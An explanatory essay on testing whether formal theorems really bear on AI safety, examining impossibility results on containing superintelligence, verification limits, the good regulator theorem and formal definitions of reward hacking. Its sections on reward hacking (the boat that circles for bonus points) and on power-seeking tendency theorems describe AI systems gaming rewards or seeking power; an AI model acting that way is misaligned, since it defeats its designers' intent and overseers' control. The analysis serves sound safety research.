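# How to judge whether a formal theorem bears on AI safety

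## What it takes for a theorem to bear on AI safety

A theorem is a mathematical statement that has been proved. Nearly every theorem can be written in the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion follows." In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, some researchers use theorems to argue that nobody can build a safe AI of a certain kind, and others use them to argue that a particular design would be safe.

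A theorem bears on a real system when its assumptions hold well enough for that system and its conclusion changes what one should expect or do. A proof alone doesn't guarantee either condition. Following the mathematician David Hilbert, *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, some statement A and the statement that A implies the new one. None of these statements has to refer to a computer, a person or a harm. For example, "a program that never produces output never produces harmful output" is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't help someone who wants a program that does something.

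### From the formal statement to the headline

The formal statement is the exact sentence that the proof establishes, with its definitions and assumptions. The headline claim is how a title, an abstract or a news report presents that result. The two can differ greatly. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) concerns universal approximators, which are model classes that can approximate any function of some broad kind as closely as desired. Its corollaries supposedly rule out whole research programmes, including Constitutional AI (training a model against a written set of principles), debate between AIs, and interpretability research.

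Getting from a formal statement to a headline of that size takes four things. To begin with, the proof has to be sound.

The theorem's defined terms also have to match their ordinary meanings. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, show that safety, trust and human-level generality are incompatible under their definitions. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, so a system that gets one date wrong counts as unsafe even if it harms nobody.

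The theorem's assumptions must also fit the real system. Whether they do is a modelling question that mathematics cannot settle. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* bases its case against Constitutional AI on the premise that following a complex constitution requires universal approximation. That premise is a claim about a training method, so it needs separate evidence.

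Finally, the conclusion has to be large enough to matter. Even when there is a proof that nobody can do a task perfectly, people may still be able to do it well.

These are all necessary, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a flawless proof does not fix a badly chosen definition.

### A filter that errs on 1% of inputs

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a chatbot to block requests for help with making weapons. Write f(x) for the filter's verdict on a message x and h(x) for the correct verdict. The company's engineers prove that

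Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ 0.01, for x drawn at random from D.

D is a probability distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible message, and the probabilities add up to one. The engineers chose D to resemble ordinary traffic.

Now an attacker writes the messages. The theorem is still true, but D no longer describes the messages the filter receives. The filter may fail on as much as 1% of D, and the attacker needs only one message on which it fails. If the error rate is the full 1% and the errors are of the kind the attacker wants, even an attacker who draws messages at random from D has a 1 − 0.99^k chance of finding such a message within k tries, which is about 63% for 100 tries and 99% for 500. The attacker can then send that message repeatedly, and the filter will err each time.

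That is a break at the assumptions. The other links can break just as easily:

- The proof may have a gap. Perhaps the engineers tested 200 random messages, saw no errors, and treated the measured rate as the true one. A filter with a true error rate of 1.5% would pass that test about one time in twenty.
- The terms may mislead. If h(x) comes from contract workers who looked for the names of weapons, "error" means disagreement with those workers, and a careful request that names no weapon counts as harmless.
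- The conclusion may be too small. If one message in a hundred asks for help with weapons, a filter that blocks nothing at all errs on exactly 1% of messages and satisfies the theorem.

Each of these breaks removes the theorem as a reason to trust the filter, but doesn't show that the filter is bad. The company then has to rely on whatever other evidence it has.

The engineers proved an average-case result, which covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A worst-case result would cover every input, including those an attacker picks, and is usually much harder to prove. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of the field's negative theorems, ties safety to worst-case guarantees, which it models as a game against an ideal adversary. Average-case results can also be misleadingly pessimistic. The survey discusses the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that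 all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all learning problems. Real problems have structure, and some algorithms do better than others once a theorem takes structure into account.

### Three kinds of theorem

An impossibility theorem, or no-go theorem, is a proof that nothing can meet every requirement on a given list at once. For example, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that gives public advice heard by both an attacker and a defender, and proves a trade-off between helping the defender and keeping the advice public.

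Many impossibility theorems concern the limits of algorithms, which are finite sets of exact instructions that a machine can follow. A type of question is undecidable when no single algorithm correctly answers every instance of it. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this for all programs, and Rice's theorem extends the result to many other questions about what programs do. Particular instances of an undecidable question can still be easy, such as whether a program that prints "1" and then ends will stop.

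News reports tend to miss this distinction. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026) presents the halting problem as a refutation of the technological singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will bring runaway progress. The inference works only if "singularity" means a machine that can solve every problem, which is how the article describes it. An AI could transform the world without being able to determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts.

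Calling a problem intractable is a weaker claim than calling it undecidable. An intractable problem has an algorithm, but researchers believe that the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. It is also the first argument in a Russian-language news article, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proven mathematically"). According to the article, twenty cities give 2.4 quintillion combinations, and the calculation takes 77 years. But that is the time needed to try every route. The Held–Karp algorithm, known since the 1960s, takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 420 million for twenty, which a laptop finishes in seconds. For large enough n, this algorithm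 also takes too long. But an AI can be safe without finding shortest routes, so the headline's claim needs a further argument connecting the problem to AI safety.

A guarantee theorem is a proof that a system meeting certain conditions has a desired property. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, study an AI trained only to estimate how probable statements are, with no reward for the effects of its answers. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. The second is the factor by which training can raise that share. They prove this bound, but they argue on other grounds that both numbers are small. They also exclude adversarial queries,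 which defeated the filter, from the theorem's scope.

A tendency theorem is a proof that most agents or systems of a defined kind behave in a certain way. These theorems usually use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that sets what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open. Bengio and colleagues cite that work, among others, to support the much broader claim that power-seeking and self-preservation are near-universal consequences of pursuing goals. Checking the proof can't settle whether the broader claim follows, because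 that depends on what "most" counts and on whether trained systems resemble optimal policies.

### Are theorems worth seeking?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much effort theorems deserve.

Defenders of such theorems argue that if a powerful AI could do irreversible damage on its first failure, trial and error is too dangerous, and evidence from weaker models may not carry over to it. A theorem applies to any system that meets its assumptions, however capable, including successors that the system itself builds. Defenders accept that their assumptions will be rough at first. They plan to start with assumptions so modest that real systems clearly meet them, check the consequences by experiment, and then add more detailed assumptions to reach stronger conclusions. They point out that computer scientists analyse algorithms on idealised machines and that the results hold, with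 small corrections, on real ones.

Theorems can also help people evaluate research, because they give them something definite to check. In an essay on automating alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits the sciences' good record to experiments and formal methods. Where research has neither, people think and argue, and often still disagree. Carlsmith expects experiments to matter more than proofs, however.

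Sceptics answer that the assumptions that would matter cannot be written down. Nobody has a formal description of a real person, including their biases and changes of mind, that a proof could use. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology also have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In *The Guarantee Is a Chimera*, Smith (2026) compares networks with people, since nobody can guarantee that a person will never cross a red line.

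The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, considers proofs about neural networks themselves. Even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers describes a different object from the network that actually runs. Some researchers propose to prove safety relative to a "world model", a formal description of the system's surroundings. The speaker objects that someone must still show that the world model is accurate. One of the talk's examples is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. The speaker thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Advocates of such proofs say they mainly pursue the more mundane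 goal of software, hardware and infrastructure that a hostile AI cannot exploit.

Theorems have a mixed track record. In the online discussion of *A Brief Case for Theorems*, one commenter couldn't think of any field of security where theorem-proving had really helped, while others named cryptography, planes and trains. Another commenter judged that proofs about deep learning, the technique behind today's large models, had mostly failed.

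If a theorem correctly shows that assumptions X imply safety, then the probability of safety is at least the probability of X. Someone who is 60% sure of X should therefore be at least 60% sure of safety. That bound is very useful to someone with no other evidence, but adds little for someone already 90% sure from testing. So theorems are most useful where testing is weak and the assumptions are easy to confirm. The assumptions can be easy to confirm for a cryptographic protocol, but at present they are not for a large network talking to millions of people, and there the sceptics have the stronger argument. Defenders mostly concede that theorems matter less if AI improves gradually enough for people to learn from each generation of systems.

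AI systems can now prove results as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, which Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes as a hopeful sign for automated safety research. But someone still has to state the right theorem, and that is becoming the harder part. *Theoretical Alignment’s Second Chance* aimed to put safety questions to AI provers, but found that users of the proof-checking language Lean had not yet formalised most of the objects involved, such as Nash equilibria and computational complexity.

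Brcic and Yampolskiy call impossibility results the most prudent approach to long-term AI safety, because knowing what cannot work narrows the search before anyone knows the solution. Their survey lists more than forty results and sorts them by what causes the limit: deduction, induction, the inability to tell two cases apart, trade-offs, or lack of computing resources. Yet they also found some theorems too specific, or dependent on unstated assumptions that limit their use. In their table, they question the definition of "superhuman" in the result that nobody can predict a superhuman AI. They also note that the claim that some AI decisions have no explanation both accurate and comprehensible treats an explanation as a mathematical proof. Yampolskiy's own theorem that AI is uncontrollable holds "under degenerate conditions", and according to the survey, the same proof would show that nobody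 can have perfect explicit control over another human being, or over themselves. They list three new theorems of their own as proof sketches.

In their view, the deductive results still rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. This conclusion is substantive, but much weaker than "safe AI is impossible".

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to begin with the quickest checks. Reading a definition takes minutes and checking a proof can take weeks, so checking the proof comes third, even though the proof is the first step in the argument.

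1. Restate the theorem: what exactly does it assume and conclude, and about which systems?
2. Look up the defined terms and compare them with their ordinary meanings.
3. Check the proof, by hand or by computer.
4. Test the assumptions against the real system.
5. Work out what the conclusion changes in practice.

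## Restating the theorem: which systems does it cover?

The first check is to rewrite the theorem in plain words, keeping every quantifier ("for all" and "there exists") in its original order, and compare the result with the headline claim. Changing the order of the quantifiers can change the theorem's meaning.

"For every program, some method correctly answers whether it is harmful" is trivially true. Any one program either is harmful or isn't, so either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is right about it. This doesn't help anyone decide whether to run the program, because they don't know which method to trust. "Some single method correctly answers, for every program, whether it is harmful" is a much stronger statement, and many impossibility theorems about checking AI prove it false. People who overread these theorems usually conclude that nobody can ever show any particular AI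 to be safe.

### From halting to harm

Turing's result on the halting problem has a short proof. Suppose a program H takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program halts on that input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and asks H whether P halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H answers "halts", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will get a sequel, and D to an author who looks up the entry and does the reverse.

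With its quantifiers stated, the theorem is that for every halting checker, there is a program and an input on which the checker fails. Adding a special case for that program produces a new checker, which fails on some other program or input.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, carry the result over from halting to harm. They use a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another:

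1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T in isolation from the outside world harms nobody.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. A universal harm checker would judge HaltHarm correctly, so its answer would reveal whether T halts on I.
5. T and I could be anything, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Therefore no universal harm checker exists.

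The argument relies on almost nothing specific to harm. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, had already proved the general result. In modern terms, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines by counting them. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this restriction when they describe Rice's theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

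Rice also noted the result's limit in the paragraph explaining it: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. By containment they mean a control strategy that stops a program from acting on the world if it would harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. The second condition matters because a strategy can prevent all harm by blocking every program, or by running only programs with a valid safety proof. The theorem excludes only strategies that stop every harmful program and never stop a harmless one.

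Much of the paper's wide press coverage presented it as refuting the possibility of safe complex AI. Within weeks, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept that no procedure can judge every program, but point out that engineers want to know about particular programs and can often prove things about them. Such proofs are obviously possible for trivial programs, but researchers have also formally verified an operating system. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

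This reply is right about the theorem, but it offers less comfort than it may seem to, because not every safe program has a safety proof. Suppose a reliable proof system could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. A checker could then run any program while searching through all the proofs, and eventually either the program would stop or the proof would turn up. The checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so some programs must run forever without the system containing a proof that they do.

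CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. But it is easy to write one that is unpredictable in practice. For example, a program of a few lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Nobody could show that this program runs forever until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, some 350 years after Fermat stated it.

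Most of CSER's examples are programs that people wrote to be understood. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes that programmers could understand well-designed programs despite Rice's theorem, whereas nobody understands how neural networks compute what they do. So a proof about a particular network may be possible but far beyond our ability to produce.

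Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs. To meet it, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, that its inputs include all the inputs such programs can take, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to a single fixed program across all its inputs. No algorithm can decide, for every input, whether this one machine will do harm, because the input could be a description of HaltHarm.

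CSER questions whether the assumption holds, arguing that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines and that even a very capable AI wouldn't need to. That argument was easier to accept in 2021. AI coding agents now routinely write and run new programs, so the part of the assumption about running arbitrary programs comes fairly close to describing them.

The part about the harmful operation is weaker. The first step of the reduction relies on the fact that any program can run harmlessly in isolation. So the danger comes from giving a program unguarded access to harmful actions, and engineers can guard that access without solving the halting problem. A web browser, for example, runs whatever code a page sends and is built to keep that code away from the user's files, whether or not the code halts. When an AI talks to people or operates machinery, guarding that access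 requires judging whether a given message or action would do harm. That may be extremely hard, but it is a different difficulty from the one in the theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. Their proof doesn't establish this claim about what useful AI requires.

The practical consequence they describe is also much milder than the title suggests. In the best case, they write, people will have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive" when judging whether a machine is harmful. Engineers of bridges and aircraft accept positive error rates too. The theorem does not settle how to get the rate that low for a superintelligence.

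A problem that no single algorithm can solve for every case may still be solvable case by case, as the paper's busy beaver example shows. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among those with the same number of states, writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is a busy beaver. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that people may still settle the question for any fixed number of states, but that the methods must become more complex without limit as the number grows. When they wrote, the five-state case was open, with about 40 machines unresolved. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled it with a computer-checked proof covering all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines.

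### Building only from proved parts

Even if no checker works on every program, developers can restrict themselves to programs that a checker can handle. Melo and colleagues make this case in the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and its 2025 journal version. They prove again that no algorithm decides, for every AI, whether it always satisfies a given judge, a function that marks each output as acceptable or not. They then propose starting from a finite set of components and operations proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many AI systems, all proved to have the property.

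The main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers also halts. Harmlessness, unlike halting, is often lost when parts are combined. A program that encrypts files and a program that deletes old encryption keys may each be harmless, but running one after the other can make the files permanently unreadable. For a property like harmlessness, someone has to prove that each way of combining the parts is safe, and that proof is most of the work.

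Melo and colleagues suggest two ways to use halting. The direct one is to check a network on every possible input. There are 2^L inputs of length L bits, so a network that takes black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels would need about 10^236 checks.

The easier way is to pass the network's output through a filter, which substitutes a harmless dummy answer if the judge disapproves. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but it requires extra computation on every query and reduces accuracy whenever the dummy answer replaces a useful one. It also requires a judge that correctly captures what people want, which the paper describes as the main difficulty in practice.

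Autonomous agents add another difficulty. A language model halts because its developers cap the length of its answer, but an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose forcing it to end, with a global step counter or a built-in parameter that eventually drives the system into a final state. They acknowledge that their version that penalizes the agent for running too long would reduce what it can do over time. They also want the number of steps to be tractable, and give 2^80 as an example. A million machines, each checking a billion steps a second, would need about 38 years to check that many.

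The journal title's claim that halting machines "resolve the undecidability" also needs restating, because halting alone is not enough for checking an AI in advance. For any program T, we can write another that, given a number n, runs T for n steps, then gives a harmful answer if T has halted by then and a harmless answer otherwise. The new program finishes on every input, but it is harmful for some n exactly when T halts, so no algorithm can judge all programs of this form. Rice had already shown in 1953 that considering only functions that always give an answer does not help. The exhaustive check works only because Melo and colleagues also fix the length of the input, which leaves a finite list to go through. The filter needs only halting, since it examines one output at a time. Even where alignment becomes decidable, the answer may be that the system is misaligned, and the preprint states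 that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem".

### Finite systems and the 2026 papers

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting theorem does not apply to them. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it will repeat itself forever. So an algorithm can decide whether it halts by watching it for 2^M steps. But one kilobyte of memory gives about 10^2466 states, so the question is decidable but intractable, at least by brute force.

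Several papers from 2026 extend the argument to general AI or to finite systems, and they quantify over different things.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable all at once. For networks that can carry out any computation, Agarwal relies on Rice's theorem, but notes that deployed language models are not strictly such networks because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For ordinary feedforward networks, the relevant result is that verification is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. This result concerns the general problem of verifying any network against any specification of a certain form, so particular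 networks can still be easy to verify. Fortnow makes the same point about NP-complete problems in general: modern tools often solve or approximate practical instances well, so people now respond to NP-completeness by trying other approaches instead of giving up.

In Agarwal's own experiment, for example, a standard verification tool tried to certify that a network with 2 inputs and 32 hidden units kept its output above a threshold throughout a square region. The tool succeeded on up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. This shows that one fast method gives loose bounds, though Agarwal presents it as confirming the impossibility. An exact check would be quick, because 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each piece.

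Agarwal's other theorem is supposed to show that any sound and tractable procedure must reject some aligned systems. The proof assumes that the procedure learns about a system only by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. In the paper's running example, a system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a number θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A test input can distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 only if it falls between those two values. However many inputs a tester tries, the aligned system with θ = 0.05 will give the same outputs on all of them as some misaligned system with a very slightly higher θ. But a verifier that opens the file and reads θ needs no tests. The accurate restatement is "for every procedure that only observes behaviour", which excludes methods that analyse the network's weights.

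In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues, in reply to Melo and colleagues, that undecidability remains even when systems are finite. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no algorithm decides, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. Those structures have no upper limit on size, whereas a developer whose hardware has a maximum size faces a finite list of configurations. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that safety is decidable for any one fixed structure, but adds that deciding it can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case. That makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and, most researchers believe, intractable. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that not every safety specification is this hard to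 check.

The same paper considers systems that rewrite themselves. It takes a rewriting rule that makes some safe programs unsafe, and shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether applying the rule once preserves the program's safety status. It concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

That conclusion does not follow, because it treats a statement about all programs together as a statement about each one. Let "safe" mean that a program always gives an answer, which is the paper's own example of a property. Suppose the rule compares each of a program's answers with its answer to the input 0. If the two are equal, the new program gives the old answer plus one. Otherwise, it runs forever. This rule meets the theorem's conditions and makes many safe programs unsafe. But a program that answers 0 to every input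 becomes one that always answers 1, then one that always answers 2, and so on. It never stops changing, yet a one-line proof by induction shows that every future version is safe.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment as inevitable for sufficiently general AI, on the basis of Turing's and Gödel's theorems. Undecidability alone cannot support that claim, because even if no algorithm can sort all programs into aligned and misaligned, it doesn't follow that every general program is misaligned. The paper's experiments, ten debates among language models with 1,029 comments in total, measured how readily the models changed their opinions and don't address which systems the theorem covers.

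### "Mathematically impossible" in the news

The news articles from autumn 2026 make the same mistake more openly. *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически*, from October, first describes Rice's theorem fairly well: no program can analyse arbitrary code and guarantee that it behaves predictably under all conditions. It then concludes that nobody can prove mathematically that AI will always behave safely. This conclusion drops the word "arbitrary" and so turns a limit on universal checkers into a limit on every proof about any AI.

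The article attributes its case to a "study" in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but gives no author, title or date. The study is very probably Rice's own paper, because the article cites Rice's theorem and the year 1953, and the society's records place his paper in volume 74 of that journal, in 1953. If so, the result is 73 years old. Rice's paper contains nothing about AI, delivery routes or quantum computers, so the article's other arguments must come from elsewhere. One of them is that six safety parameters with ten settings each would require enormous computing power, because there are a million combinations. A laptop can list a million combinations in under a second, though testing an AI on each would take longer.

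*Межа суперінтелекту*, from September, similarly claims that nobody can create an AI that fully verifies another AI and guarantees its safe behaviour under all conditions. Rice's theorem rules out an AI that does this for every other AI, but it does not rule out one AI finding a proof about a particular other AI, especially one that engineers designed with such a proof in mind.

The theorem does rule out some products. Suppose a company claims that its scanner can take any code an AI agent writes, always give a verdict, and never be wrong about whether the code could do harm. A buyer can reject that claim without testing the scanner, and faster hardware or a more intelligent scanner won't make it true. A scanner with a weaker guarantee could still be worth buying, and the buyer should ask which programs it gives no verdict on and how often it is wrong about the rest.

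## Checking what the defined terms mean

The second check is to replace each key term in the headline claim with its formal definition and reread the claim. It also helps to look for trivial things that satisfy the definition and obvious cases that it leaves out. Panigrahy and Sharan, for example, define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything is safe by this definition, and so is one that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent.

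### Is every good regulator a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is one of the best-known papers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. It concluded that a brain that regulates well must learn by forming models of its environment. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents the result as a law that every good regulator must be, or contain, a model of its system. If so, any AI that controls something well has a model inside it, which researchers might hope to find and read.

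In the theorem, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together fix an outcome Z. A good regulator is one that makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, even if that outcome is undesirable. The paper uses an airport as one example, and an air traffic controller there would achieve zero entropy if every plane crashed.

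To prove this, suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make Z more predictable, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only if the outcome stays the same. That variation is unnecessary, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

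The result is only that the action is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with this property a model of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function can even be constant. A padlock that keeps a shed shut in every kind of weather is a simplest optimal regulator, so by this definition it is a model of the weather.

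The definition also excludes things we would ordinarily call models, such as a computer that simulates the weather in detail but flips a coin to choose between two equally good responses. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators can be just as successful, but call them unnecessarily complex. So "every" in the title is wrong too. With the definitions substituted, the title becomes "Among regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, the simplest always respond to the same state in the same way."

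John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, which leaves it nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth's repair makes the regulator work with partial information that arrives in two rounds. It sees some data X, stores a summary M, and later sees further data Y before it acts. The theorem needs four conditions:

1. The regulator's decisions are optimal.
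2. It has to carry information from the first round to the second.
3. It stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.
4. Y can set many different tasks. Whenever two values of X call for different beliefs about the system, some value of Y makes the best response differ too.

Then M must hold exactly the probability of each system state given X, in some encoding. Suppose a nurse examines a patient in the morning and leaves the shortest possible note for a doctor, who will choose a treatment in the evening from whichever drugs are in stock. If the stock could be almost anything, the note has to give the probability of each disease and needs nothing else. An M like this is much closer to what people mean by a model, and the padlock no longer qualifies as one. But this result relies on assumptions that few real systems meet exactly, since trained networks are neither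 optimal nor as economical as possible.

Richens and colleagues drop optimality and economy, and ask for competence instead. Their world model is a table giving, for each state and action, the approximate probability P of each possible next state. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions. On every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. They prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

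|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.24 when n is 11, and at most 0.075 when n is 101.

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Roughly, the agent tries an action repeatedly and aims for it to lead to a certain state either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of these options, and the value of k at which its choice changes shows how likely the action is to lead to that state.

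A padlock fails this definition because it does the same thing whatever goal it receives. But an enormous lookup table that lists a good action for every goal and history meets it without doing any planning. "Contain" therefore means that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it. Their competence condition also excludes an agent that knows its world well but plans badly. An agent whose goals are always one step away only needs to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent gives no useful bound on any single transition probability.

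The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, though agents that act partly at random yield less accurate estimates. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which made the theorem's bound useless, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

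So replacing the terms with their definitions changes the meaning of this headline far less than it changed the one from 1970. Richens and colleagues hope that developers could extract such models from capable agents and use them to make the agents safer. The developers would need to describe the goals in terms of states they can already name, and the theorem doesn't identify anything inside the network that they could read.

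### What "hackable" means

Reward hacking happens when an AI earns a high score on the reward its designers wrote while doing badly at what they wanted. In a well-known case, an AI steering a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course. The written reward is a proxy for the true reward, which captures what the designers want.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average total true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its average total proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

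J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem concerns sets of policies that include all randomised ones. If the true reward does not value all policies equally, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. In their abstract, Skalse and colleagues mention only the first kind, but doubling every true reward gives a proxy of the second kind.

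An example with three possible actions shows why the condition is so hard to meet. The AI acts once, and the proxy ranks the actions correctly.

| Choice | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 1 |
| Second action | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third action | 0 | 0 |
| First action 45% of the time, third action 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Moving from the second action to the mix raises the proxy reward from 0.4 to 0.45 and lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0.45, so the pair is hackable. Raising the second action's proxy reward to 0.499 doesn't fix this, because a mix that takes the first action 49.95% of the time still has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the second action. With the other two proxy rewards fixed, only a value of exactly 0.5 makes the pair unhackable.

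This case differs from what most people fear. The loss is 0.05, and an AI that kept raising its proxy score would end up at the first action, which is also the best by the true reward. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an AI that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to be a risk in training.

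The definition can also exclude cases that people fear. Suppose an AI must choose one of three actions and cannot randomise. The true rewards for the actions are 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. No switch between actions raises one reward and lowers the other, so the pair of rewards is unhackable by this definition. Yet the second action gets the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward.

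Skalse and colleagues require a guarantee that covers every pair of policies because nobody can predict which policies a training process will pass through or where it will stop. Researchers have seen proxy and true reward rise together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed. Imperfect proxies still fail if we consider only policies with high proxy scores, because the theorem also applies to the policies close to the proxy's best. In the three-action example, taking the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% gives a proxy reward of 0.94 and a true reward of 0.95. Taking the first action 94.5% of the time and the third 5.5% gives 0.945 for both, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. The definition counts this as a failure even though the loss is only 0.005, because it ignores the size of the loss.

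They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking, but later they argue that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That inference depends on the everyday meaning of "hackable", because in the three-action example, fully optimising a proxy that is hackable by their definition gives the best possible result.

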